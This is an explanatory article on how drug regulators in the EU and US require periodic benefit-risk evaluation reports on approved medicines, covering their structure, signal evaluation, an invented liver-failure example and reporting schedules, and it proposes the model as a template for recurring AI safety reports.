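# Periodic benefit-risk reports on medicines as a model for recurring AI safety reports

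## Why do approved medicines need regular safety reports?

Drug regulators in the European Union, the United States, Japan and many other places require companies to report at set intervals on medicines that are already on sale. In the current international format, each report covers what the company has learned about a medicine's harms and benefits, and ends with a judgement on whether the benefits still outweigh the harms. These reports were originally called periodic safety update reports (PSURs). The 2012 international format is called the periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER). The EU uses the 2012 format but kept the name PSUR because EU legislation still uses it, as *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)* from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains. EMA assesses medicines for the EU together with the national authorities.

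### What approval trials cannot show

Regulators approve medicines based on clinical trials, which are smaller and more controlled than ordinary medical practice. The standard account of trials' limits is in EMA's *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013), the European edition of a text from ICH, the international body in which regulators and drug makers agree on common technical rules. Trials enrol a limited number of people, often leave out patients who are at higher risk or who take other drugs for other illnesses, and yield little data on long-term treatment. Trial staff also monitor participants closely, so they can catch a failing liver on a blood test and stop the drug. After approval, the drug goes to older and sicker people who are monitored less carefully.

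New medicines are tested in a limited number of people before approval. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) reports how many people had received at least one dose of each of 498 new medicines before the EU approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. About half of all the medicines had been given to fewer than 1,000 people. These counts include healthy volunteers as well as patients.

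If a reaction affects a fraction $p$ of users, the chance that a trial programme of $n$ people includes no cases is $(1-p)^n$. For a reaction that affects 1 user in 10,000 and a programme of 1,787 people, that chance is about 84 per cent. If a programme of that size finds no cases, it can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above roughly $3/n$, or 1 in 600. For the median orphan medicine, it can rule out only rates above 1 in 110. Once a million people take the drug, a 1-in-10,000 reaction will harm about a hundred of them. Even if a single case had appeared in a trial, it would seldom have shown that the drug was the cause, since people also fall ill for unrelated reasons.

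The yearly median number of people studied before a new medicine's approval was about 1,900 in 2011 and has mostly stayed below 900 since 2017. Ordinary medicines, counted separately, show no such decline over the longer run. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, found a median of 1,708 for 2000 to 2010. The overall decline largely reflects a change in the mix of medicines. Orphan medicines made up a fifth of the earlier sample and over a third of the later one, and Bouwman and colleagues also point to faster approval routes and to drugs aimed at narrow groups of patients.

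Studies done before approval are also limited by how long patients take the drug. A 1994 ICH guideline recommends that a drug for long-term use against a condition that is not life-threatening be given to at least 1,000 people before approval, including 300 for six months and 100 for a year. ICH gave no reasoning for these thresholds. Of the 154 ordinary medicines for chronic use in the Bouwman sample, 83 met the six-month recommendation. The true share is probably higher, because the public assessment reports gave no usable number for another 57. Even studies that meet every threshold provide almost no information about a harm that takes three years to develop.

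Evidence of harm can emerge after a medicine is approved, as it did with Picato, a gel for a sun-related skin condition. Before its approval in 2012, 1,165 people had used it, none of them for longer than three days. Later evidence linked it to a higher incidence of skin cancer, and it left the EU market in 2020. Of the 42 withdrawals in the sample, it was the only one that the company attributed to safety; companies gave commercial reasons for the others. Bouwman and colleagues conclude from this that follow-up after approval has been adequate. The low number of safety withdrawals does not establish this, because harms that nobody has noticed yet don't lead to withdrawals either.

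### From one illness to a new warning

If a 70-year-old woman develops jaundice a month after starting a new arthritis drug, her jaundice is an *adverse event*, which EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) defines as any untoward medical occurrence in a patient who has received a medicine, whatever the cause. (Pharmacovigilance means detecting, assessing and preventing the harms of medicines.) It is also an *adverse reaction* if it is a harmful and unintended response to the drug, where a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. Her doctor does not have to prove the link. If the doctor reports the case unprompted, it counts as a suspected reaction unless the doctor states that the drug did not cause it. A reaction is *serious* if it causes death, is life-threatening, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, or results in lasting disability or a birth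 defect.

The report goes to the regulator or to the marketing authorisation holder, the company legally responsible for the approved medicine. One case of jaundice proves little, but several similar cases may amount to a *signal*. A signal is information that suggests a new causal link between a drug and a harm, or a new aspect of a known link, and that is likely enough to be true to justify checking. The new aspect might be that a known reaction is more common or more severe than previously thought. After the check, the company either refutes the signal or classes it as a risk, which is *identified* if the evidence is adequate and *potential* if the suspicion remains unconfirmed.

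ICH's guideline gives the fictional example of a drug with rash among its known risks. Within six months of approval, the company receives four reports of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction, with no other apparent explanation. It has a dermatologist review the cases, searches the literature and concludes that the risk is real. It then adds a warning and writes to the oncologists who prescribe the drug.

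Four cases could be many or few, depending on *exposure*, meaning how many people used the drug and for how long. A rate of harm is the number of cases divided by exposure, so four cases among 5,000 users would usually mean a much higher rate than four among five million.

The company and the regulator put their conclusions in the *product information*, which in the EU consists of a summary of product characteristics for health professionals and a leaflet for patients. Its wording differs between countries, so the company also keeps its own worldwide statement of known risks, the *reference safety information*, and compares findings with it to see whether they are new.

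### Two channels of reporting

Suppose that some of the jaundice patients begin to die. The company must not wait until its next periodic report to disclose this. Under EU rules, it is an emerging safety issue, a finding that the company considers urgent because it could greatly alter the balance of risk and benefit, or affect public health, and could call for prompt action. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) lists examples that include an unexpectedly high rate of fatal reactions in a study and the suspension of the drug by a regulator outside the EU. In the United Kingdom, MHRA's *Guidance on pharmacovigilance procedures* gives the company three working days to notify the national regulator once it has established that a finding meets the definition. A weakness of the definition is that it depends on the company's own judgement of what is urgent.

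Companies and regulators also look for signals outside the periodic report. They regularly search databases of suspected reactions, such as the EU's EudraVigilance and the World Health Organization's VigiBase, by reading individual cases, running statistical tests, or both. The regulator should therefore already know about the most serious findings in a periodic report by its *data lock point*, the cut-off date for its data.

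ICH said in 2012 that the periodic report is not meant to give first notice of significant new safety information or to detect new concerns. EMA (2026) similarly advises companies that urgent findings generally belong in other procedures, such as signal management. CIOMS's *International Reporting of Periodic Drug-Safety Update Summaries* (1992) made the same distinction: "A safety update by its nature is not an alert." CIOMS, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, is a Geneva body that brought regulators and manufacturers together to design the first common format for these reports.

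Periodic reports are mainly useful for reviewing the evidence as a whole. People judge each safety alert as it arrives, based on what they know at the time, and nothing in that process requires them to go back over the whole record. For the periodic report, the company has to compare its *interval data*, what it has learned since the last report, with its *cumulative data*, everything known since the drug's first approval or first trial. A known reaction that slowly becomes more frequent as older patients start taking the drug might never trigger an alert, but it should show in that comparison.

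CIOMS also intended the reports to provide reassurance. Its format required companies to cover a fixed set of topics, including overdose, pregnancy and long-term treatment. A company with no significant news on a topic had to say so, which let regulators see that it had checked.

In practice the two channels overlap. Under EMA's rules, a company that finds a signal in EudraVigilance can include it in the periodic report, submit a separate notification, or apply to change the terms of the authorisation. EMA and the national authorities also check periodic reports for new risks. The 2012 wording is best read as a rule against waiting for the periodic report to deal with a new risk.

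### From the 1992 format to the PBRER

CIOMS began with the practical problem that, around 1990, a company selling one drug in several countries had to write different reports from the same data. Italy required a report every January and July, while Germany required one two years after launch and another after five. Australia asked only for reaction reports from its own territory, while France asked for them from all countries. Each country counted from its own approval date, so regulators who compared reports were looking at different periods.

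A working group of about 20 people from regulators and companies met six times between 1989 and 1991, and ten companies tested the draft format on real products. The group proposed a single report that would go to every regulator at the same time, on a schedule that started with the drug's first approval anywhere in the world. The narrative would run to no more than about ten pages. The report would list the individual cases from the past six months and close with a critical opinion from a person responsible for drug safety. It would include cumulative data only to put an issue in perspective, and it would have no section on benefits. To measure exposure, the group preferred numbers of patients or prescriptions, but it would accept the tonnage sold because companies often lacked those numbers.

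CIOMS could propose a report format but could not make it law. Its format became the basis of E2C, the guideline that ICH adopted in 1996 (Simmons, 2011, *CIOMS IX and ICH E2C (R2)*). According to the Federal Register notice of the draft (1996), ICH took the matter up because the same drug may be on sale in one country and still in development in another, so it makes little sense to treat safety information from the two stages separately. The 1996 report, renamed the PSUR, set new safety information against exposure to decide whether the reference safety information needed to change. A revision in 2003 added clarification and some flexibility. Harmonisation remained incomplete, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted in its guidance on that revision that only some ICH countries had put the 1996 guideline into effect.

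By the end of that decade, some within both ICH and the EU thought the PSUR had fallen behind the rest of drug safety work, according to *The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management* (Ebbers, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2012). The EU changed its law in 2010, and ICH finished the PBRER guideline in December 2012.

One technical change was that companies now sent individual case reports to regulators electronically, and software could search them for patterns. A regulator that already holds the cases in a database gains little from a printed list of them. Another change was the spread of risk management plans, in which a company sets out a drug's known and suspected risks, the gaps in knowledge and what it will do about each. The EU had required one for every newly licensed product since 2005. A company could end up describing the same risks in the plan, in the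 PSUR and in a third document on ongoing trials, not always consistently. ICH therefore designed sections of the new report so that companies could reuse them word for word in other documents.

The remaining reason was that ICH had come to believe a risk means little unless it is weighed against the benefit. A chance of liver damage that would be intolerable in a hay fever drug may be acceptable in one that prolongs the lives of cancer patients, and readers can't distinguish the two cases from a report that covers only the damage. The PBRER therefore added a formal evaluation of benefit and gave more weight to cumulative knowledge. The addition is smaller than the new name suggests, because ICH expects a concise discussion of benefit to be enough unless the balance of benefit and risk has changed significantly since the last report.

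### The parallel with AI models

AI models can be compared with medicines because both have the same gap between testing and use. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer tests it before release and commonly publishes a *system card*, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A developer may also write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. After release, far more people use the model than took part in testing it, and they use it in more ways than the tests covered. Harms that are rare, that build up slowly or that affect users the testers did not think of may become apparent only then. A drug company in that position has to review its evidence on a fixed schedule and show the result to a regulator, which raises the question of whether an AI developer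 should do the same.

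## What must a drug report contain?

A PBRER consists of a title page, an executive summary and 20 numbered sections. EU law prescribes this structure, according to EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VII* (2013). In sections 1 to 5, the company describes the drug, any safety measures taken by the company or others, and how many people have used the drug. It presents the evidence in sections 6 to 14, interprets it in 15 and 16, evaluates benefit in 17, weighs benefit against risk in 18 and proposes what to do in 19. Section 20 contains the appendices.

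EMA's *ICH guideline E2C (R2)* (2015), a set of questions and answers on the format, reserves sections 6 to 14 for data and findings and puts the company's interpretation in later sections. An assessor can therefore look at a table of liver reactions, for example, before reading the company's explanation of them.

### Rules for the whole report

A company writes one report per active substance, whatever forms it sells. If it sells the same corticosteroid as an inhaler for asthma, a nasal spray, a tablet for Crohn's disease and a suppository for ulcerative colitis, one report covers all four, with separate subsections where the uses differ. Whoever reviews the inhaler then also sees a harm that first appears with the tablets. Regulators can agree to separate reports in exceptional cases, such as when patients put a substance on the skin for one disease and swallow it for an entirely different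 one. Two companies that sell the same substance each report on their own products.

Each report must also stand alone. Under the previous version of the guideline, companies could send "bridging" and "addendum" reports that made sense only alongside earlier reports, but ICH has abolished both. In each report, the company now presents data from the reporting interval in the context of the cumulative data. It may reuse text from earlier reports if it has checked that nothing has changed.

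Under ICH's guideline, a company should write a detailed account when important new safety information has emerged and a concise one when little has. It may shorten a section but not omit it, and if it has nothing to report there, it must say so, as in the 1992 format. It must also state which data it could not get and why. For example, the maker of an old generic drug may have no access to the original trials and may have to rely on published accounts of them.

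Several sections can be reused in other documents. A company that is still running trials on an approved drug also writes a development safety update report, the annual report on drugs under study. If both reports have the same data lock point and cover the same year, the company can use the same text in both for approval status, trial findings, laboratory studies and literature. If one report covers six months and the other twelve, much of the text will no longer fit. The list of safety concerns in section 16 can come from the risk management plan, though EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026) now allows the two lists to differ. A company may drop a risk from the plan once ordinary measures control it but still have reason to follow it in the periodic report. Separate lists make sense for each document, but they lose some of the consistency that shared sections were meant to bring.

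### The drug and the people who take it

Section 1 introduces the drug, and section 2 gives the date of its first approval, the approved uses and doses, and the countries that have approved it. Section 3 covers significant actions taken for safety reasons anywhere in the world during the reporting interval. These include a suspended authorisation, a trial that an ethics committee refused, a new restriction on who may take the drug, and a warning letter to doctors. Regulators in one country can then learn what regulators elsewhere have done.

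The company must also give the reason for each action, if known. EMA's 2026 note singles out the phrase "interruption of the placing on the market" as too vague. It could mean that a company stopped selling a drug in one country because of a contaminated batch or because patients had died, and an assessor elsewhere would respond very differently to each.

In section 4 the company lists significant changes to its reference safety information, such as a new warning, a newly recognised reaction or an interaction with another drug, and it attaches the current version as an appendix. In the EU it must also state whether the approved product information needs to change. Otherwise a company could add a reaction to its worldwide safety information without updating the patient leaflet.

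Section 5 covers exposure to the drug. The company reports how many people have received the drug in trials since the first trial began, and estimates how many have taken it in ordinary use, both during the interval and since first approval. Where it can, it breaks down the figures for ordinary use by sex, age, approved use, dose, formulation and region. ICH still prefers a count of patients, then days of treatment or prescriptions, and lastly the quantity sold. EMA also wants the length of treatment, preferably in *patient-years*. One patient-year is one person taking the drug for a year, or twelve people taking it for a month each.

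The denominator can change because a company has changed how it estimates the number of users. For example, a company might switch from sales figures to prescription records and find half as many users, which would double every rate in the report. It must therefore explain its method, use the same one in each report, and, if it switches, give the results from both methods in that report.

Section 5 also covers use that the regulator never approved. EU law requires an analysis of how actual use differs from approved use, and ICH gives the example of an epilepsy drug that doctors prescribe for nerve pain or migraine. The section also includes overdose, abuse, and use in groups that the trials left out, such as pregnant women or people with kidney disease.

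### The evidence, source by source

Section 6 consists of tables, which the company may not interpret there. One table counts serious adverse events in the company's trials for the drug, any comparison drug and placebo. It includes events that nobody attributes to the drug, because comparing whole groups leaves less need to judge the cause of each event. If strokes are as common on placebo as on the drug, the drug probably does not explain them, whatever each patient's doctor thought. Another table counts suspected reactions from ordinary use, with interval and cumulative numbers side by side. This table has no placebo column, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting a periodic report.

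The company then goes through its other sources. Section 7 covers its own trials, including ongoing trials and long-term follow-up, but the company must not unblind a trial just to fill in the report. Section 8 covers observational studies, in which researchers follow patients whose treatment they did not choose. Section 9 covers trials run by others and medication errors, including errors that harmed nobody and circumstances that could lead to an error. Section 10 covers laboratory and animal studies, and must include any such study that the company ran to address a specific safety concern, whatever the result.

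For section 11, the company searches the literature more widely than it would for individual cases. EMA's 2013 guideline lists findings that a search for cases might miss, including pregnancies that ended normally and overdoses that caused no symptoms. These matter because case reports are nearly all about people who came to harm. Ten birth defects among a hundred published pregnancies, for example, suggest a very different risk than ten defects reported alone.

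Section 12 includes findings from related periodic reports, such as those of a partner company. Section 13 covers trials in which the drug failed to work against a serious or life-threatening illness. ICH treats such failure as a possible harm in itself, since a patient who takes an ineffective drug to prevent clots may have a heart attack that another drug would have prevented. Section 14 covers important information that arrives after the data lock point, while the company is writing the report.

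### From signal to risk

Safety databases produce many statistical alerts, each meaning that a drug and a reaction appear together more often than the rest of the database would suggest. An alert becomes a signal, and is added to the signal table in section 15, only if the company decides after an initial check that it deserves further evaluation. A single well-documented case, a trial result or a question from a regulator can also be a signal.

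A new aspect of a known risk can count as a new signal. EMA's 2013 guideline gives the example of a company learning that a patient's liver failed when the drug was already known to cause temporary rises in liver enzymes, the blood markers of liver damage. New information can also reopen a refuted signal.

The table gives each signal's source, the date the company became aware of it, the key data, the evaluation method, the action taken or planned, and whether the signal is still open. It also gives the closure date for closed signals, so a regulator can see how long the company took to close them.

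To evaluate the signal, the company must review all the evidence it holds, including the EU's EudraVigilance database, and weigh the evidence for and against the drug being the cause. According to EMA, useful clues in individual reports include how long after starting the drug the patient fell ill, whether the patient recovered after stopping it (*dechallenge*) and whether the illness returned when the patient took it again (*rechallenge*). EMA also mentions the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. These include the association's strength, its consistency across studies and whether higher doses bring more harm. FDA's *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment* (2005) adds the absence of symptoms before treatment, consistency with the known effects of similar drugs, and the lack of any other explanation.

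A report must state the search terms the company used to find cases, because doctors file some illnesses under more than one name and a search for one name may miss reports under another. EMA gives the example of juvenile idiopathic arthritis and Still's disease. The company must also be careful about which cases it excludes. EMA does not let it exclude a case solely because the reporting doctor believed the drug was not the cause. FDA advises against routinely excluding *confounded* cases, those with another possible cause. Patients with complicated illnesses nearly always have another possible cause, and the drug may still have harmed them.

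The evaluation can end in three ways:

- **Refuted.** The company has evidence against a causal link. Once PRAC, EMA's drug safety committee, agrees to close the signal, the company returns to ordinary monitoring, and in principle nobody should ask for further follow-up as a precaution.
- **Still open.** The evidence settles nothing. The company takes the question up again in its next report, or in a faster procedure if the matter is serious or urgent. If a second evaluation is also inconclusive, the decision to continue depends on the harm's medical importance, the number of people exposed, the likely effect on the drug's overall balance and the weight of the evidence.
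- **Classed as a risk.** The company calls the risk identified if the evidence is sufficient to conclude that the drug causes the harm, and potential if it is not.

EMA requires reasoning that an assessor can follow, but it does not say how much evidence is sufficient, and a threshold that suited both a rash and a liver transplant would be hard to set. For each closed signal, the company must describe the trigger, the background, the data sources, the search, the results and the conclusion. If it decides that the drug does or may cause the harm, it must also explain why this will or will not affect the balance of benefit and risk. EMA describes past evaluations in which companies mentioned deaths without discussing them, which led to a series of questions from the assessor.

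These evaluations appear in section 16.2. A signal that is still open at the data lock point generally has only a row in the section 15 table, with a summary of the data and a plan. The report may therefore give the least detail on the questions the company is most unsure about.

In section 16.1, the company lists the important risks as they stood at the start of the interval, along with important gaps in knowledge, such as a lack of data on children. In 16.3, it discusses new information on known risks that does not amount to a signal. In 16.4, it uses cumulative data to describe each important risk in full, including how often it occurs, how precise that estimate is, who is most vulnerable, whether doctors can predict or prevent the harm, and whether patients recover. A risk is important if it could affect the drug's balance of benefits and risks or public health, and ICH would normally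 count any risk that belongs among the warnings on the label. A common reaction may be unimportant if it is mild and passes. Regulators can classify risks differently, so a company may have to list the same harm as an identified risk in the EU and a potential risk in Canada.

In Section 16.5, the company reports whether its safety measures have worked. A July 2025 amendment to the EU rules also requires it to report how far those measures have been put into practice.

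### An invented example: liver failure

Suppose a company sells an arthritis drug whose reference safety information already mentions temporary rises in liver enzymes. Before the current reporting interval, the company had received five reports of liver failure. It evaluated them, found other possible causes in most of the patients and refuted the signal. During the interval, it receives seven more reports. These figures are invented.

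| Period | Reports of liver failure | Patient-years | Reports per 100,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the interval | 5 | 300,000 | 1.7 |
| During the interval | 7 | 100,000 | 7.0 |
| Cumulative | 12 | 400,000 | 3.0 |

The rate has risen about fourfold, but the report's layout makes the rise look smaller. Sections 5 and 6 show interval and cumulative figures, and a reader who compares the interval rate of 7.0 with the cumulative rate of 3.0 sees a factor of 2.3. The cumulative rate already includes the seven new cases, so the reader has to subtract them and work out the earlier rate to see the whole change.

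If the reporting rate had never changed, each of the 12 reports would have had a one-in-four chance of falling in the interval, which accounts for a quarter of the patient-years. The probability of seven or more falling there would then have been about 1.4 per cent. However, the tables may contain hundreds of different reactions, so a few will show rises this large by chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is also very wide, from just above 1 to about 17. The numbers therefore justify an evaluation but cannot replace it.

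They are also rates of *reporting*, and the true incidence of liver failure may be quite different. Doctors report only some of the cases they see, and nobody knows what fraction. Suppose 17 in every 100,000 patients a year had liver failure throughout, but doctors reported one case in ten before the interval and about four in ten during it, perhaps because a journal had published a striking case. The reporting rate would have risen from 1.7 to 7 even though the true incidence stayed the same. The denominator is uncertain too, because the company estimates it from prescriptions or sales, and some patients never take the tablets they buy.

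Patient-years can also mislead. If the drug harms the liver mainly in the first three months, the number of cases depends on how many people start it. 100,000 patient-years could mean 100,000 people who each took the drug for a year, or 400,000 who each took it for three months. At the same risk per person, the second group would produce about four times as many cases. Many new patients starting the drug and soon stopping could therefore account for the whole rise.

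Other explanations are more worrying. Doctors may have begun to prescribe the drug to older patients, at higher doses, or together with another drug that strains the liver. A manufacturing fault may have contaminated some batches. The explanation may also be clerical. Two hospitals may have reported the same patient, or the company may have changed its coding dictionary or how it estimates exposure.

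Reporting rates are easier to interpret alongside the background rate, which is how often the condition occurs in people who do not take the drug. FDA recommends estimating that rate and justifying the denominator in detail, as Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2005) reported. Suppose 2 in 100,000 similar patients a year develop liver failure without the drug. The earlier reporting rate of 1.7 was below the background rate, but this proves little when most cases may go unreported. The new rate of 7 is above the background rate even before any allowance for missing reports. If the true incidence had been 17 all along, only reporting would have risen, and the drug would have been causing about 15 extra cases per 100,000 patient-years throughout.

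To report the finding, the company would give the interval and cumulative exposure in section 5, explain how it estimated them, and show that the share of patients over 75 has grown. The table in section 6 would show 7 and 12 reports of liver failure, without comment. In section 15, the company would reopen the refuted signal and enter the date it noticed the new cases. If it had judged the finding urgent, it would have told regulators at once, outside the periodic report.

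After removing duplicates, the company reviews all 12 cases for section 16.2. Four of the seven new patients had no other apparent cause of liver failure. All four fell ill within three months of starting the drug, and two recovered after stopping it. Nobody took it again, so there is no rechallenge evidence. The company also rechecks the five old cases and finds that it had dismissed two only because the reporting doctor blamed something else. In its trials, liver enzyme rises were three times as common on the drug as on placebo, which suggests a mechanism. The company decides that the evidence is sufficient to class liver failure as an important identified risk, although one could argue for calling it a potential risk because the numbers are small.

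It then describes the risk in section 16.4. Because this section uses cumulative data, the obvious figure is 3 per 100,000 patient-years, which averages a worrying year with three times as many patient-years from quieter periods. A candid company would also give the worrying year's rate of 7, state the uncertainty around both figures, and say that neither is an incidence.

### Weighing benefit against risk

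Starting in section 17, the report covers the drug's benefits. The company summarises what it knew about them at the start of the interval (17.1), adds what it has learned since (17.2), and assesses the two together (17.3). It considers how large the effect is and how long it lasts, how good the studies were, how the drug compares with others, and whether the trial results hold for patients in ordinary practice. If the original approval relied on an indirect measure, such as a blood marker in place of survival, the company must report evidence that casts doubt on that measure. Benefits can fade even if the drug doesn't change, for example when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic.

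In most reports all this takes up little space. EMA assumes that the balance is positive at the start of each interval, because regulators judged it so at approval and have reviewed it since, so the report needs to establish whether anything has changed. Repeating the trial results every year would not help with that, and ICH tells companies to leave out new results that only confirm what was already known. A detailed analysis is needed in three cases: there is important new information on risk, there is important new evidence that the drug does not work, or a regulator has requested an unscheduled report.

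One weakness of this premise is that a drug's benefit depends partly on what else patients could take, and a better treatment can appear without any news about the drug itself. Section 18.1 partly addresses this by requiring the company to describe the medical need and the alternatives, including no treatment. But it is doubtful that a brief description repeated from one report to the next would reveal that a drug was slowly losing its advantage.

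In section 18.2, the company weighs the drug's benefits against its risks, without considering cost. It picks out the *key* benefits and risks, those that matter most to the overall balance, and judges each approved use separately. It may also have to judge groups of patients within one use separately. The comparison is deliberately uneven, because risks count from every use of the drug, including unapproved ones, but benefits generally count only for approved uses. If a drug approved only for epilepsy also helps many people with migraine, the company leaves out that benefit but includes any harm the drug does them.

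ICH prescribes no method for this comparison. Most simply, the company argues in words, stating its assumptions and how uncertainty affects the result. It can also use a structured framework, and *Implementing Benefit-Risk Assessment for the Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report* (2016) notes that both companies and regulators had recently developed some. A framework of this kind typically sets out the main effects side by side in common units, with the strength of evidence for each. A fully quantitative version also gives each effect a weight. If the drug prevents $b$ bad outcomes and causes $r$ cases of a harm in the same number of patients, and one case of the harm counts as much as $w$ of the outcomes prevented, the balance is positive as long as

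$$b > w \times r, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w < \frac{b}{r}.$$

Suppose the arthritis drug spares 1,000 patients a joint replacement for every 100,000 patient-years of use, compared with no treatment. If doctors report every case of liver failure, the true incidence is the reported 7, and subtracting the background rate of 2 leaves 5 cases caused by the drug. The benefit then outweighs the harm unless one liver failure is at least as bad as 200 joint replacements. But if doctors report only one case in ten, the true incidence is 70, the drug causes 68 cases, and the benefit outweighs the harm only if one liver failure is less bad than about 15 joint replacements.

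If an older drug with no effect on the liver prevents 950 of the same 1,000 operations, the new drug's advantage shrinks to 50. The threshold is then 10 with 5 extra liver failures and below 1 with 68. With 68, the new drug would be the worse choice even for someone who thought liver failure no worse than a hip replacement.

The arithmetic is simple, but the company still has to judge how bad liver failure is. A company that argues only in words has to make the same judgement but can more easily avoid stating it. The calculation also shows where better evidence would matter most. In this example, the result depends almost entirely on the fraction of cases that doctors report and on how good the alternative is, and much less on the precise number of joint replacements. A single score can look more certain than the guesses behind it, so ICH asks any company that uses a quantitative method to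 summarise that method.

The company would probably conclude in section 18 that the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks for patients whom the older drug has not helped, but no longer do for patients who already have liver disease. Section 19 contains the resulting proposals. The company adds a warning about liver failure to its reference safety information and proposes the same change to the EU product information, along with a ban on use in people with liver disease. It recommends blood tests before treatment and monthly for the first three months, writes to rheumatologists, and plans a study of health records to measure the true incidence.

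These are proposals, and the regulator may want more or something different. In the EU, regulators can restrict or remove an approved use after assessing a periodic report, but they can't add a new one unless the company applies for it separately. The company will have to show in section 16.5 of its next report whether doctors ordered the blood tests.

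## How often is a drug report due?

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) sets a standard schedule for periodic reports. A company reports at least every six months from the drug's approval, even before it starts selling the drug. It keeps to that interval until two years after the drug first goes on sale in the EU, then reports once a year for two years, and every three years after that.

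A late launch does not shorten the two years of six-monthly reports that follow it. A company that waits three years before selling an approved drug will write about six reports in that time, with little to put in them, and must still write four more in the two years after launch. The rule makes sense because regulators want to follow the drug's early use, which starts at launch rather than at approval.

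Every report needs a data lock point. The company normally sets it from the drug's *international birth date*, the date any company first received approval, in any country, for a product containing the active substance, whether as a tablet, an injection or another form. Under FDA's edition of the ICH guideline, if one region requires reports every six months and another requires them every year, the company can use the same lock point for both whenever they fall due together. The two reports then contain the same cumulative data and differ only in their interval data.

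The company has 70 calendar days after the lock point to submit a report that covers a year or less, and 90 days for a longer period. The lock point counts as day 0. ICH set these deadlines to allow for the PBRER's wider scope. Regulators can also ask for an extra report at any time, and the company normally has 90 days to submit it.

### One drug's first eight years

Suppose FDA approves a new drug on 10 January 2018, before any other regulator. That day becomes the international birth date. The EU approves the drug on 10 July 2018, and the company starts selling it there on 10 January 2019. Under the standard schedule, the company would owe EU regulators these reports:

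| Report | Data lock point | Due by | Stage of the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 January 2019 | 21 March 2019 | Six months after EU approval |
| 2 | 10 July 2019 | 18 September 2019 | Six-monthly after launch |
| 3 | 10 January 2020 | 20 March 2020 | Six-monthly after launch |
| 4 | 10 July 2020 | 18 September 2020 | Six-monthly after launch |
| 5 | 10 January 2021 | 21 March 2021 | Six-monthly after launch |
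| 6 | 10 January 2022 | 21 March 2022 | Yearly |
| 7 | 10 January 2023 | 21 March 2023 | Yearly |
| 8 | 10 January 2026 | 10 April 2026 | Three-yearly |

The ninth report would have a lock point of 10 January 2029.

During the six-monthly stage, a case that reaches the company the day after a lock point appears in a periodic report about eight months later. A case that arrives on 11 January 2023 may not appear in one until April 2026, more than three years later. Urgent findings go through the faster channels, so only the review of the whole record has to wait, and the wait is longest for the oldest drugs. This schedule suits harms that show up early in a drug's life, but it is less suited to a harm that takes ten years to develop, or to a drug that doctors start giving to a different kind of patient in its seventh year.

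### The US schedule

American rules require more reports, but each one covers less. *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company to report every quarter for three years from the date of US approval and once a year after that. Quarterly reports are due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, and annual ones within 60 days of the approval's anniversary. The interval never lengthens to three years, however old the drug is. FDA can also require quarterly reports again, for example after it approves a major change to the product.

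In its first eight years, the hypothetical drug would need 12 quarterly and 5 annual reports in the United States, compared with 8 reports in the EU. The American report contains a summary and analysis of the period's adverse events, an analysis of the urgent reports already sent, and a history of any action taken, such as a change to the label. The company also attaches the individual cases that it did not have to report urgently. The periodic report leaves out cases from abroad, from the literature and from post-approval studies, except in the analysis of urgent reports. The rule does not require the company to evaluate the drug's benefit.

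A company that already writes a PBRER for other regulators can ask FDA for a waiver to send it instead. FDA's *Providing Postmarketing Periodic Safety Reports in the ICH E2C(R2) Format* (2016) gives the conditions. The company must still submit the individual cases, list all the cases it sent during the interval, and describe any changes to the US label.

A company can use the waiver to change the format more easily than the frequency. In the first three years, it can ask to report every six or twelve months instead of every quarter, and FDA decides case by case. After that, FDA still expects a report every year. A company that writes a PBRER only every three years must submit a report in the American format in each of the two years between. With a waiver for six-monthly reports, the company in the example would send FDA 9 PBRERs and 2 American-format reports over the eight years. It could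 reuse 8 of the PBRERs in the EU.

The two systems may move closer together. FDA plans to propose a rule that would modernise its safety reporting and align it better with international practice, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. In Australia, the regulator, the TGA, usually asks for annual reports for three years after it registers a product.

### The EU reference date list

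In the EU, the standard schedule is now mostly a fallback. It formally covers medicines approved before July 2012 for which regulators have set no other dates, and medicines with no dates in their own authorisation or the EU reference date list. A drug approved in 2018 would follow the dates in the table only if regulators had chosen those intervals.

The list exists because many companies may sell the same substance. In the EU, one set of assessors now reviews the reports on all medicines with the same active substance in a single assessment (PSUSA), so those reports need a common lock point. For each substance, the list gives the reporting interval, the next lock point, the submission deadline and the EU reference date. The reference date is the date of the substance's first approval in the EU, which may be later than its international birth date.

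The list is legally binding, as EMA's *Introductory cover note to the List of European Union reference dates* (2019) explains. It overrides the standard schedule and, with an exception for conditional approvals, any reporting frequency in a drug's marketing authorisation. Substances approved in only one EU country are not on the list, but a company that sells its product in only one country must still follow it if other companies have approval for the same substance elsewhere in the EU.

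EMA published the first version of the list in October 2012 and usually revises it every month. A change to a substance's dates takes effect six months after publication, which gives companies time to prepare. Companies can request a change for public health reasons, to avoid duplicate assessments, or to match schedules abroad.

The list also shows which makers of generic drugs must report. EU law normally exempts them because the company that developed the original drug has to report on the whole substance, including cases in EudraVigilance that involve generic versions. If that company leaves the market, there may be nobody left to write the report, so regulators can require the generic makers to do it.

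### How regulators choose an interval

Assessors review the interval each time they assess a substance's reports, and PRAC can recommend a new one, so an old drug can return to a shorter cycle. EMA's 2013 guideline lists several reasons for more frequent reports, including limited safety information on a new product, a new use that brings in new kinds of patients, likely use in groups that the trials hardly covered, and a potential for misuse or dependency.

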